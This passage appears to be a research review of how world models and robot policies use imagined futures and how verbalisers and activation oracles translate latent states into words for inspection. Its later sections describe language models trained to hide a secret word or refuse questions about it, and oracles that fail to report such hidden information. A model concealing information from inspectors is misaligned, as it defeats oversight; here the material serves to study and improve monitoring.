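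The RoboTwin average hides large differences between tasks. In scenes without clutter, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, while the joint and video-first versions managed 52% and 50%. Without that task and two others (opening a microwave and putting a can in a basket), both imagining versions would lead Fast-WAM by about a percentage point. The near-tie therefore depends on a few tasks, but because those tasks were picked out after seeing the results, this comparison doesn't show that imagining is better.

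The RoboTwin test was also less demanding than its randomised scenes suggest. Half of the trials used scenes with randomised backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height, but the training data included 25,000 demonstrations in such scenes and only 2,500 in clean ones. *GreenWAM* (2026), which introduces another world action model, lists results from a leaderboard that allows only 50 clean demonstrations per task. On that leaderboard, Fast-WAM scores 77.8% in clean scenes and 1.9% in randomised ones.

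Imagining does seem to help when there is less training data or the scenes are less familiar. In *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained their own copies of Fast-WAM and the joint version on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. They also took copies trained on LIBERO and tested them in LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions. Their new model, LAWA, imagines a short sequence of codes for how the scene will change and generates no future video while acting.

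| Test | Fast-WAM | Joint | LAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 76.3% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| A tenth of the demonstrations | 56.0% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 60.0% | 70.4% | 74.4% |

The joint version's lead over Fast-WAM grew from 2.5 points to 8.1 when demonstrations were scarce. LAWA did at least as well as the joint version and took 42.9% less time, so an imagined future can help the robot even when there is no video for a person to watch. This comparison is less controlled than the one with Fast-WAM, because LAWA learned its codes partly from extra videos of people handling objects, and without them it did worse than the joint version.

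### Corrupting and reversing the imagined future

These comparisons are all between separately trained policies, so they can show that one robot manages without imagining, but not whether another robot uses what it imagines. The second robot could still rely on its imagined future, and go wrong if that future were altered, even if the first performs just as well without one.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a Samsung-led team, studied both questions in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. They first compared two pairs of policies. The relevant difference within each pair was whether the action part could read the generated future. On LIBERO-Plus, access to the future raised success by 16.14 points in one pair and 14.93 in the other. On familiar household tasks with a humanoid robot, it lowered success by 2.33 and 4.00 points.

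They then took the two policies that could read the future and altered it while the policy was running. The future consists of two latent slots, one for each of two successive stretches of time. In one experiment, they mixed each slot with up to 50% noise, keeping its average and variance the same. In the other, they swapped the two slots so that the later part of the future came first. The current image stayed the same in both. These are the results for the strongest version of each change:

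| Change to the imagined future | Setting | Change in actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | familiar and unfamiliar | under 1% | not substantial |
| Reversed order | familiar | 2.3% to 2.4% | 6% to 11% |
| Reversed order | unfamiliar | 12.8% to 14.4% | 24% to 32% |

The reversal result shows that these policies do act on the future they generate, especially in unfamiliar scenes. This is compatible with the Fast-WAM result. In familiar scenes, the current image may be enough to determine a good action, so a policy can learn to act almost as well without the predicted future. When the camera or lighting changes, the policy's learned link between image and action becomes less reliable, and the predicted future gives it more guidance.

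The evidence for this explanation has some gaps. Tang and colleagues' familiar and unfamiliar tests differed in robots and tasks as well as familiarity. It is also unclear whether access to the future helps or hurts in familiar scenes. It slightly lowered success in their tests but raised it by 2.5 points in the LAWA paper's comparison, which also covers 24 tabletop tasks. On recorded data from real robots, a policy with access to the future predicted human operators' actions slightly better than one without it (53.8% of action values were close to the operator's, against 51.8%), but Tang and colleagues did not run these policies on a robot.

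Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on the order of events in the future and not on its exact content. However, order is part of the content, so the policies may depend a good deal on content that shows which way things move. If the gripper is predicted to be 12 cm from the wall in the first slot and 14 cm in the second, it is moving away from the wall. Swapping the slots reverses the direction, whereas noise leaves it visible.

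The noise experiment also can't show what would happen if the robot imagined a different outcome, because a noisy video of an arm reaching for a blue cup still shows an arm reaching for a blue cup. A policy that follows the video closely and one that ignores it could both act the same with or without the noise. Reversal instead produces a future that makes no sense, and a policy may act badly on nonsensical input even if it hasn't read an outcome from it.

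A better test would replace the whole future with a coherent alternative. The experimenter would keep the current image and the instruction to pick up the blue cup, but swap in a sharp, physically possible future in which the arm picks up the red one. If the arm reached for the red cup, the imagined outcome would be controlling the action, whereas reaching for the blue cup would mean the policy was relying on the image and the instruction. *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026) raises the related question of whether such policies adapt to all their inputs or mainly reproduce the behaviour associated with the current observation.

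### Choosing among imagined futures

A world action model can serve as a planner by sampling several futures with their actions, scoring the futures, and carrying out the action from the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N, can help only if the actions lead to different results and better results get higher scores.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested these two conditions with Cosmos Policy in simulated kitchens. At each of 48 decisions, they sampled 16 candidate actions. For each candidate, they restored the simulator to the same state, carried out the action, and let the policy finish the task.

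| How the candidate was chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% |
| By the model's own value estimate | 66.7% |
| By a vision-language model's judgement of progress | 66.7% |
| By similarity to the current image | 68.8% |
| By the actual outcome, in hindsight | 79.2% |

No score did better than chance. In 42 of the 48 decisions, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. In the other six, an average of 17.7% of candidates succeeded, and a perfect choice would therefore have added

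$$\frac{6}{48}\,(1 - 0.177) \approx 0.103,$$

which is the whole gap between 68.9% and 79.2%. The predicted images were also nearly the same. In a separate sample of 194 decisions, two futures for the same decision differed by an average of only 0.6% in their pixels. When the robot carried out longer stretches of each plan, the value estimate did slightly better than chance (51.6% against 50.2%), but a perfect choice would have reached 59.4%.

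Even the 79.2% is too optimistic as a target, because it includes luck. If four identical actions each have a 50% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$, yet no method of choosing between them can do better than 50%. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, measured this effect by continuing from each candidate several times. They first reproduced a similar gap of 12.3 points. When they then chose the candidate that had done best in three continuations and scored it on a fourth, only about 9% of the apparent gain remained. In a larger test on LIBERO-Plus, they estimated that a selector could obtain between 24% and 52% of the apparent gain from Cosmos Policy's samples.

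Choosing among the sampled movements offered little gain because they typically ended within 0.15 to 0.35 cm of one another. Gao and colleagues therefore made new candidates by shifting the planned movement by about 2, 5 or 10 cm in different directions. The new candidates led to clearly different outcomes, and the best shift raised success by up to 16 points.

These more varied candidates let them test whether an imagined future contains any sign of how the task will end. They trained linear probes on Cosmos Policy's latents to rank the candidates within each decision, then compared the rankings with the actual success rates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relation.

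| Source of the ranking | Average correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Probe of the imagined future | 0.19 |
| Probe of the real future | 0.15 |
| The model's value head | 0.01 |

The imagined future is only weakly related to success. Poor prediction is not the main reason, since the real future predicted success no better. Both show the scene shortly after the movement, when it is often too early to tell how the task will end. The signal also reflected more than the chosen action, since the predicted frames kept a correlation of 0.11 with success after Gao and colleagues removed everything that a probe of the action could explain.

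The value head, which is meant to estimate how well things will go, used almost none of this information. It was good at telling promising situations from hopeless ones, scoring up to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. But choosing an action requires comparing futures that start from the same situation, and its rankings of those were close to random. A robot that relied on this value head could therefore choose an action even after correctly imagining that it would fail.

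Gao and colleagues replaced the value head with two readouts. One predicts whether the planned movement will fail. If it predicts failure, the other ranks the shifted alternatives by their imagined futures. This raised the success rate from 76.9% to 81.6%, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks the readouts weren't trained on. The imagined futures may contribute little to this improvement, though. In a cross-validation test on familiar tasks, a simpler ranker that used only the current state and the direction of each shift gained 1.9 points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full method.

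In *World-Coherent Decoding*, selection depends on a different kind of score. Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, worked with LingBot-VA, which generates a future and then derives the actions from it. For each candidate $n$ they computed

$$c_n = \lambda\,\tilde s^{\,v}_n + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde s^{\,a}_n ,$$

where $\tilde s^{\,v}_n$ is high if the model considers the video improbable and $\tilde s^{\,a}_n$ is high if the model had to revise the actions heavily while generating them. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. Once the robot has gathered some experience, a small network replaces the first term with a prediction of how far the video will be from what the camera later records.

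The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest cost. In randomised scenes, after limited training on such scenes, this raised success from 55.8% to 60.9%, while choosing at random gave 53.5%. Sampling more futures therefore did not help without a way to choose between them. The cost contains no term for completing the task, so a log of these decisions would show a preference for futures that the robot's model rated as reliable, not for futures in which the robot succeeds.

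### What the video is good for

A predicted video can warn of a failure even if the robot doesn't use it to choose its actions. *GreenWAM*'s policy generates video and actions together, and the paper compares the predicted frames with later camera footage. In 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes, the video correctly showed the failure, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order or an object dropped beside its target. The policy had no step for rejecting a bad predicted outcome, so it carried out the actions anyway. A person watching the video, or a program checking it against the instruction, could have stopped the robot in time.

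The same result is a reason not to read the video as the robot's goal. If the video shows the blocks in the wrong order, it is more likely that the model produced a poor action and accurately predicted its consequences than that the wrong order was the goal.

The video is a less reliable warning in unfamiliar scenes. *GreenWAM* attributes 13 of 20 failures in such scenes to how the policy saw the change. In some, the predicted future differed from what happened, and in others the robot grasped the wrong object, as the video had predicted. According to *GreenWAM*, DreamZero's developers likewise attribute most of its failures to errors in the generated video. Tang and colleagues found that reversing the imagined future disrupts the actions most in unfamiliar scenes. These results come from different models, but together they suggest that an imagined future influences actions most when it is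 least accurate.

An inspector can at least compare the predicted frames with the real ones as the robot works. In *GreenWAM*'s randomised scenes, the policy succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. Failure itself could make a scene harder to predict, but even judged by the first 100 steps alone, episodes with accurate predictions succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker relation in LingBot-VA, where the failure rate rose from 4.9% in the quarter of episodes with the smallest early mismatch to 21.2% in the quarter with the largest. If an alarm flagged every episode in that last quarter, almost four in five of the flagged episodes would be successes.

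Often there will be no imagined video to check. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several recent models that skip imagination when the robot runs, because it takes a lot of computation. *Bind-WAM* (2026) imagines a future only when it is unsure which object the instruction refers to, and otherwise acts directly. If such a robot is confident about the wrong object, it will reach for that object without imagining anything. An inspector could run the model again to generate the missing future, but that future, like a rollout from a trained Dreamer agent, would have played no part in the action.

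## Can latent states and plans be translated into words?

Verbalisers are models that describe another model's latent states in words. Researchers have built them for a few world models and several other kinds of network. A sentence such as "the robot will pick up the cup by its handle" would be easier to check than a picture of the predicted future, in which the viewer has to notice what matters, or a probe's output, which covers only the property the probe was trained to detect. A program could also search thousands of such sentences for the word "spill".

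### Somniloquy

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, built a verbaliser for DreamerV3 and named it Somniloquy, meaning sleep talking. It treats a sequence of latent states as a text in a foreign language:

1. Dreamer imagines 16 steps ahead, with the actor choosing the actions.
2. A linear layer turns each latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ into a vector of a fixed size.
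3. A transformer encoder reads the whole sequence and produces a second sequence of vectors.
4. A transformer decoder writes the description one word at a time, using those vectors and the words it has already written.

The translator learns from latent sequences paired with correct sentences. A narrator, which is a set of hand-written rules, produces these sentences by looking up the simulator's true state (such as where the robot and the objects are) and putting it into words. The narrator is needed only for training, so a robot could later describe its expectations in a place where nobody knows the true state.

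The translator's errors can also train Dreamer itself, through the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}} .$$

Barker and Leonetti compared this with a version that keeps the translation loss from changing the latent states. The translations were about equally good. In a simulated kitchen, the agent appeared to earn more reward when the translation loss shaped its latent states, but in a survival game the difference in reward was not significant. Inspecting an existing agent requires the second version, because the first changes the states it describes.

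Barker and Leonetti call the imagined sequence a plan, but like any rollout from a trained Dreamer agent, it is only a forecast.

### Scoring a translation

Barker and Leonetti scored translations by carrying out the imagined actions in the simulator, having the narrator describe the result, and comparing that description with the translation using BLEU-4. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share, and identical texts score 1. Scores were high throughout training in Crafter, the survival game. They were lower and varied more in the kitchen, part of the household simulator AI2-THOR, but Barker and Leonetti still judge them good.

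A high BLEU score can hide an important mistake. Suppose the translator writes "I will walk to the table and pick up the red cup", but the robot picks up the blue one. The texts share 11 of 12 single words, 9 of 11 pairs, 8 of 10 triples and 7 of 9 runs of four, so the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{9}{11}\cdot\tfrac{8}{10}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.83 .$$

The Crafter test was also easier than the normal game. Crafter usually generates a new world for every episode, but Barker and Leonetti kept the same world throughout each training run. A translator could therefore have learned where the trees were and mentioned them whenever the agent was nearby, even if the latent state contained only the agent's position.

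BLEU can't be used when the environment is random, because a correct forecast may differ from what happens. For this case, Barker and Leonetti built a gridworld with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state, counted how often each destination came up, and compared the shares $\hat p_i$ with the true probabilities $p_i$:

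$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i - \hat p_i \rvert .$$

This is the total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. If a teleporter has two equally likely destinations and 18 of 30 translations name the first, the distance is 0.1. Sampling alone would produce an average distance of about 0.07 here, even with a perfect world model and translator. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations capture the true probabilities "somewhat accurately", but do not determine what causes the remaining gap.

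### Why a mismatch has no clear culprit

Suppose the translation mentions an egg, but the robot picks up an apple. Dreamer may have wrongly predicted an egg, which the translator described correctly, or Dreamer may have predicted the apple and the translator mislabeled it. The score is the same in both cases, which Barker and Leonetti name as a main limitation. A match between the translation and the robot's action doesn't prove that Dreamer predicted correctly either, because a translator that has learned what usually happens can produce a correct sentence from a wrong prediction.

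An inspector could apply the method for splitting a post-hoc decoder's error and translate the encodings of the real future frames as well as the predicted states. If "egg" also appears in the translation of the real frames, the fault lies in the translator or the encoder.

Somniloquy is also limited to the words the narrator can produce. If none of the narrator's rules mentions a lit stove, Somniloquy will never mention one, even if Dreamer's latent state records it and the agent responds to it. When a translation doesn't mention a lit stove, a reader can't tell whether Dreamer predicts that the stove is off or Somniloquy lacks the words for it. And because the narrator describes only what happens, the translations can't explain why the agent chose its actions.

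Within these limits, a second experiment gives good evidence that the translations track real events. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model on 50,000 random steps in a small gridworld and froze it. They then trained new policies inside it, giving a reward of 1 at the first imagined state whose translation contained a requested phrase, such as "go to the red key". For all four goals, the policies succeeded every time in the real environment after 100 updates, which suggests they had not simply found latent states that the translator mistranslates. However, the test used a single fixed room, where a policy has few ways to find such states.

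### FOREWARN

FOREWARN, introduced by Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) in *From Foresight to Forethought*, describes the possible actions of a real robot arm. It combines a frozen DreamerV3 world model with a much larger verbaliser, the 11-billion-parameter vision-language model Llama 3.2. Wu and colleagues replaced Llama's image encoder with the world model and added one linear layer to convert latent states into inputs Llama can process. Fine-tuning changed less than 0.3% of Llama's weights.

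The robot's policy proposes 100 action sequences, which FOREWARN groups into six. For each group, the world model predicts 64 steps, and Llama reads every fourth state and writes a sentence about the outcome. The hand-written training sentences specify details such as whether the gripper holds a cup by the handle or the rim.

Wu and colleagues compared several inputs for writing these sentences. The table shows how often a person judged the sentence correct.

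| What the describing model receives | Cup | Bag of chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents encoded from the real future | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predicted latents (FOREWARN) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Camera images of the real future | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Current image and planned actions | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Pictures decoded from predicted latents | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Much of the gap between 0.82 and 0.35 comes from using different models to read the latents and the pictures, so it doesn't show that decoding the latents into pictures destroys most of the information. The two image rows used GPT-4o without fine-tuning, while FOREWARN's Llama had trained on these tasks. GPT-4o was right only about half the time even with real camera images. Replacing the real future with a prediction lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points and FOREWARN's by 3. GPT-4o's larger drop may mean that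 decoding lost details, or that GPT-4o interprets the decoder's pictures poorly. Fine-tuning the same model on decoded pictures would be a fairer test.

The low score for planned actions is better evidence that the world model helps, because that version also used a Llama model fine-tuned on the same sentences. But its training differed in other ways, including a learning rate ten times lower, so the world model may not explain the whole gap.

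The first two rows also provide the comparison missing from Somniloquy's tests. Using predicted latents instead of encodings of the real future lowered accuracy by only 3 points, so most of the remaining errors arose elsewhere. But the 3-point drop may understate the world model's errors, because FOREWARN's Llama was trained on predicted latents paired with descriptions of what really happened and can learn to correct the world model's regular mistakes. Its sentences then become better forecasts of the real outcome but less faithful accounts of the world model's prediction. In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues attribute most of the whole system's failures to the world model's imprecise predictions.

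Word-overlap scores were of little use for this work. Wu and colleagues tested ROUGE-L, a relative of BLEU, on sentences about the cup. It couldn't cleanly separate descriptions of the same kind of grasp from descriptions of different kinds, because the sentences shared most of their words.

### When the description is part of the decision

In FOREWARN, Llama reads the six descriptions together with the user's instruction and picks one, and the robot carries out the matching actions. An inspector can therefore read the same text that Llama used to choose.

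Using words helped most when the instruction changed. Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN with a classifier that judged the predicted latents without describing them in words. With the original instructions, both succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup. The experimenters then told the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, but the classifier never did, because it had learned to choose the handle. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

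*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, returns to decoding rollouts into images. The rollouts come from DreamerV3, and a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, describes the decoded images. The robot keeps every option that the selecting model scores above a plausibility threshold. If more than one remains, it asks the user a question, and if it finds that none of the options fits the task, it asks for a demonstration. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold using labelled examples, which lets them guarantee that the remaining options include the correct ones with a chosen probability, such as 85%.

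The guarantee assumes that the descriptions are faithful. If Gemini writes "right hole" when the robot would put the block in the left one, the selector can choose the sentence that fits the task and still send the block to the wrong hole.

### Predictions that lose their content as text

Some models predict the future directly as text. Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, in *Imagine, Don’t Narrate*, studied models of conversation, which must predict how hidden factors such as trust and resistance will change. They built a test environment where the true values of these factors are known, and examined three generative models with 117 to 350 million parameters. All three had learned the dynamics internally, but rendering their predictions as text lost 89% to 100% of the signal by five steps ahead.

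Social-JEPA, an alternative to the generative models, predicts the hidden factors without generating text. Its forecasts were 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurate as theirs, and its rollouts were more than 1,000 times as fast.

This is strong evidence against judging what such a model knows by the dialogue it generates, but weaker evidence against verbalisers. Predicted dialogue is not meant to report how much one speaker trusts the other, whereas a verbaliser could learn to write "trust will fall sharply". The models were also very small by current standards, and larger ones may lose less.

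### Asking questions about activations

Most work on verbalisers concerns language models, whose activations (the numbers they compute internally while processing text) play much the same role as latent states. *Activation Oracles* describes an earlier task called LatentQA, in which a language model answers free-form questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for this task on about a million varied examples. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder words, and the method adds an activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own internal state $h_i$ at each placeholder:

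$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same strength as the state it joins. The training questions were about the instructions a model had received, simple properties of a text, and the words before or after a passage.

The oracles could sometimes report information that wasn't in the text. In one test, models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers and don't express uncertainty, so an inspector can't judge an answer by how confident it sounds.

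In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu extended the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates an image in 28 steps. A small network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, and a Llama model uses them to answer questions about the finished image. Yamamoto and colleagues trained it on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs.

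As early as step 6, the oracle answered more accurately than a vision-language model that saw the partly finished image, including on details the user's prompt had not specified. Its accuracy was consistently low when it received no activations or activations from a different image, so it was not just guessing from the question. Layout and lighting were readable early, while textures, clothing and colours became much easier to read later. As with FOREWARN, the comparison favours the oracle, which was trained for this task, while the vision-language model was general-purpose.

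Yamamoto and colleagues also used the oracle to steer the image generator. They adjusted the generator until the oracle gave a desired answer, such as "pencil" when asked what medium the picture was made in. When they allowed only small changes to the image, the method produced the desired attribute 41% of the time, compared with 16% when the vision-language model replaced the oracle. An oracle that had only learned to guess well from irrelevant patterns would probably not have steered the image so successfully.

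This is a useful precedent for diffusion-based world models such as DIAMOND. But Stable Diffusion produces a single still image and takes no actions, so the result does not show that an oracle can read what a world model predicts will happen next.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

All of these verbalisers learn from sentences or answers that someone, or some program, has supplied. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reduce this dependence with a round trip. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words. Another, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

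$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2} ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation, so the score works like a probe's $R^2$. The models start by learning from AI-written summaries, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the round-trip training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two models could develop a private code that human readers can't understand. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

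This method can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

Researchers can also use descriptions to edit activations. While Claude was writing a rhyme about a carrot, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house".

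### Invented details and blind spots

A description with a high reconstruction score can still contain false claims. Descriptions of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

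The reconstructor helps only a little in checking individual claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Adding a detail that the activation lacks may barely affect the score, as with re-encoding a decoded picture.

Verbalisers can also fail to report information that is present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained language models to play a game in which each hides a secret word, and then trained oracles on the activations of those models. One might expect an oracle to become an expert on the model it trained on, but the reverse happened. These are the results for models that gave hints and had trained only on the game:

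| What the oracle trained on | Names the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle contained the information but didn't output it. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

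The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training example and never helped answer a question. The same could happen with a world model. If the stove is on in every training episode and no caption mentions it, a verbaliser may not learn to report it. Testing the verbaliser on facts that the experimenter has planted, as Bersia and Gaintseva did, would help reveal such omissions.

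### Which methods have reached world models

| Method | Source of its words | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Somniloquy | Rule-based narrator | DreamerV3 in simulation |
| FOREWARN | Handwritten descriptions | DreamerV3 with a real robot arm |
| Describing decoded rollouts (Yuan and colleagues) | General-purpose vision-language model | DreamerV3 in simulation and with a real arm |
| Activation oracles | Questions with known answers | Language models |
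| Oracle for image generation | AI-written questions and answers | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Natural language autoencoders | AI-written summaries, then the round trip | Language models |

All three tests on world models used DreamerV3, which has a decoder. Somniloquy and FOREWARN write their descriptions without using the decoder's pictures, so the same approach could in principle work for a joint-embedding model such as LeWorldModel. FOREWARN is close to an activation oracle that always answers the same question. Training it on many different questions would be a natural next step, and a simulator could supply the answers.

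The round trip would be harder to transfer to Dreamer, which has no words to start from. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the language model they describe, and that model already connects its activations with words. Training for reconstruction alone doesn't supply this connection. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the initial training on summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. A version for Dreamer would therefore still need captions at the start, though the round trip might later teach it to describe things the captions left out.

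The compute required is another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 16-step rollout state by state would take about 8,000 tokens. Somniloquy instead translates the whole sequence at once.

The reconstruction score also shares a weakness with Dreamer's image loss, since a description that omits a small ball could still score close to 1. An inspector can use the world model for a stricter test by starting one rollout from the original latent state and another from the rebuilt one, with the same actions and random draws. If the missing ball matters, the two rollouts should soon predict different rewards.

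## Do people understand an agent better when shown what it expects?

A picture or sentence can describe an agent's latent state correctly and still teach the viewer nothing useful. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to test the viewer. Three abilities matter most to someone who works with an agent:

- Predicting the next action means saying what the agent will do in a new situation.
- Finding the cause of a failure means saying what made the agent go wrong.
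- Knowing when not to trust the agent means stopping it when it is about to fail and leaving it alone otherwise.

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A person may correctly predict that a robot will reach for a cup but not foresee that it will knock the cup over. Many studies also ask people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the agent, but a high rating is not evidence of any of these abilities.

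### A Dreamer agent that fails to make coffee

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether pictures from a world model help people find the cause of an agent's failure. They trained DreamerV3 agents in a modified version of Crafter to make coffee from fictional recipes, with ingredients such as lava. They then tampered with the environment, recorded the agents failing, and asked people what had changed.

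Their pictures come from a reverse world model, which predicts the state before an action instead of the state after it. Singh and colleagues trained it alongside the ordinary world model on the same recorded play, with the order of events reversed. It produces an explanation as follows:

1. The user names the action $a$ that the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state $s_{t+1}$ that this action would have led to.
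3. The reverse world model predicts a state $s_t$ that could have come before it.
4. A decoder turns $s_t$ into a picture.

Bayes' rule shows why this picture can reveal what the agent needed:

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\;\pi(a \mid s_t)\;d(s_t) .$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ is how often the agent chose $a$ in that state during the recorded play, and $d(s_t)$ is how often the state came up. The reverse model therefore favours states that came up often and in which the agent often chose $a$. If someone has moved the stove, the picture might show it in its old place, where the agent still expects it.

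The study had 70 participants, recruited online. All of them watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw a generated picture with each snapshot, while the other 33 did not. Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 6.25% chance of being right.

| What the experimenters did | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
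|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. The first row is probably the most relevant to an inspector, because there the agent depended on something unrelated to its task. Only one of the 33 people without pictures identified the cause, fewer than random guessing would produce, so common sense may have misled them. Almost three quarters of the people with pictures still missed it.

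The treatment group also reported higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), higher trust (p ≈ 0.03) and lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Singh and colleagues give no average ratings, so the size of these effects is unclear. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per scenario.

The higher trust may not be a good result, since participants had just watched the agent go wrong four times. One of the statements they rated was about being wary of "the tool", so they may have had the error reports in mind rather than the agent.

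The experiment also made the pictures unusually helpful. Singh and colleagues overfitted each agent to one unchanging environment so that small changes would make it fail. The reverse model had also seen only that environment, so its pictures probably looked much like the scene before it was changed. Participants could find the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures. A screenshot of the original scene might have worked just as well, but no group received one. If an agent had been trained in thousands of different kitchens, participants would have no single original scene to use for comparison.

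The fixed lists made the task even easier, since someone inspecting a real failure first has to think of the possible causes. The pictures showed states that the agent would have needed in the past, so the study doesn't show whether people benefit from seeing an imagined future.

### Altered frames in *Pac-Man*

Singh and colleagues do not report whether the agent would have taken the desired action in the states they pictured. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did run this check on altered game frames in an earlier study, *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained an image generator to make small changes to a frame so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill but goes straight there in an altered frame without the ghost, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost.

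The altered frames produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time for the three *Pac-Man* agents in the study, compared with 20% to 28% for frames from an older method.

The three agents had learned from different rewards, so one chased blue ghosts, one sought power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five situations for each agent and named the objects that mattered most to it, scoring up to three points. They averaged 0.8 without altered frames, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one.

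The participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of altered frame improved these choices, so people's trust was no more appropriate even though their understanding had improved. Huber and colleagues suggest that people need to know which strategy suits the goal as well as which strategy an agent uses. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

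Satisfaction didn't increase with understanding either. People who saw the older method's frames were less satisfied than people who saw none (3.20 versus 3.77 out of 5), and the new method did not raise satisfaction.

The gain in understanding may be somewhat overstated. The analysis included all 30 people in the control group but only 23 of the 30 who saw the new frames. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered frames, which could apply only to the groups that had them, so the 23 who remained may have been more careful than the control group.

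Naming the object an agent cares about is still different from predicting what the agent will do. *RACCER* (2023) tests prediction more directly, comparing another kind of altered state with Huber and colleagues' frames. Participants study ten situations with explanations, then predict the agent's action in ten situations without explanations. If the explanations stayed, people could read the answer off a display that included the next action, without understanding the agent.

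### Watching two possible futures

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people possible futures instead of altered frames. Their videos of a simulated car on a motorway compare the seven steps after the agent's chosen action with the seven steps that would have followed its second choice. Both futures come from the simulator, so they are accurate, whereas a world model's rollouts may not be. Participants had to work out what each agent valued, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane.

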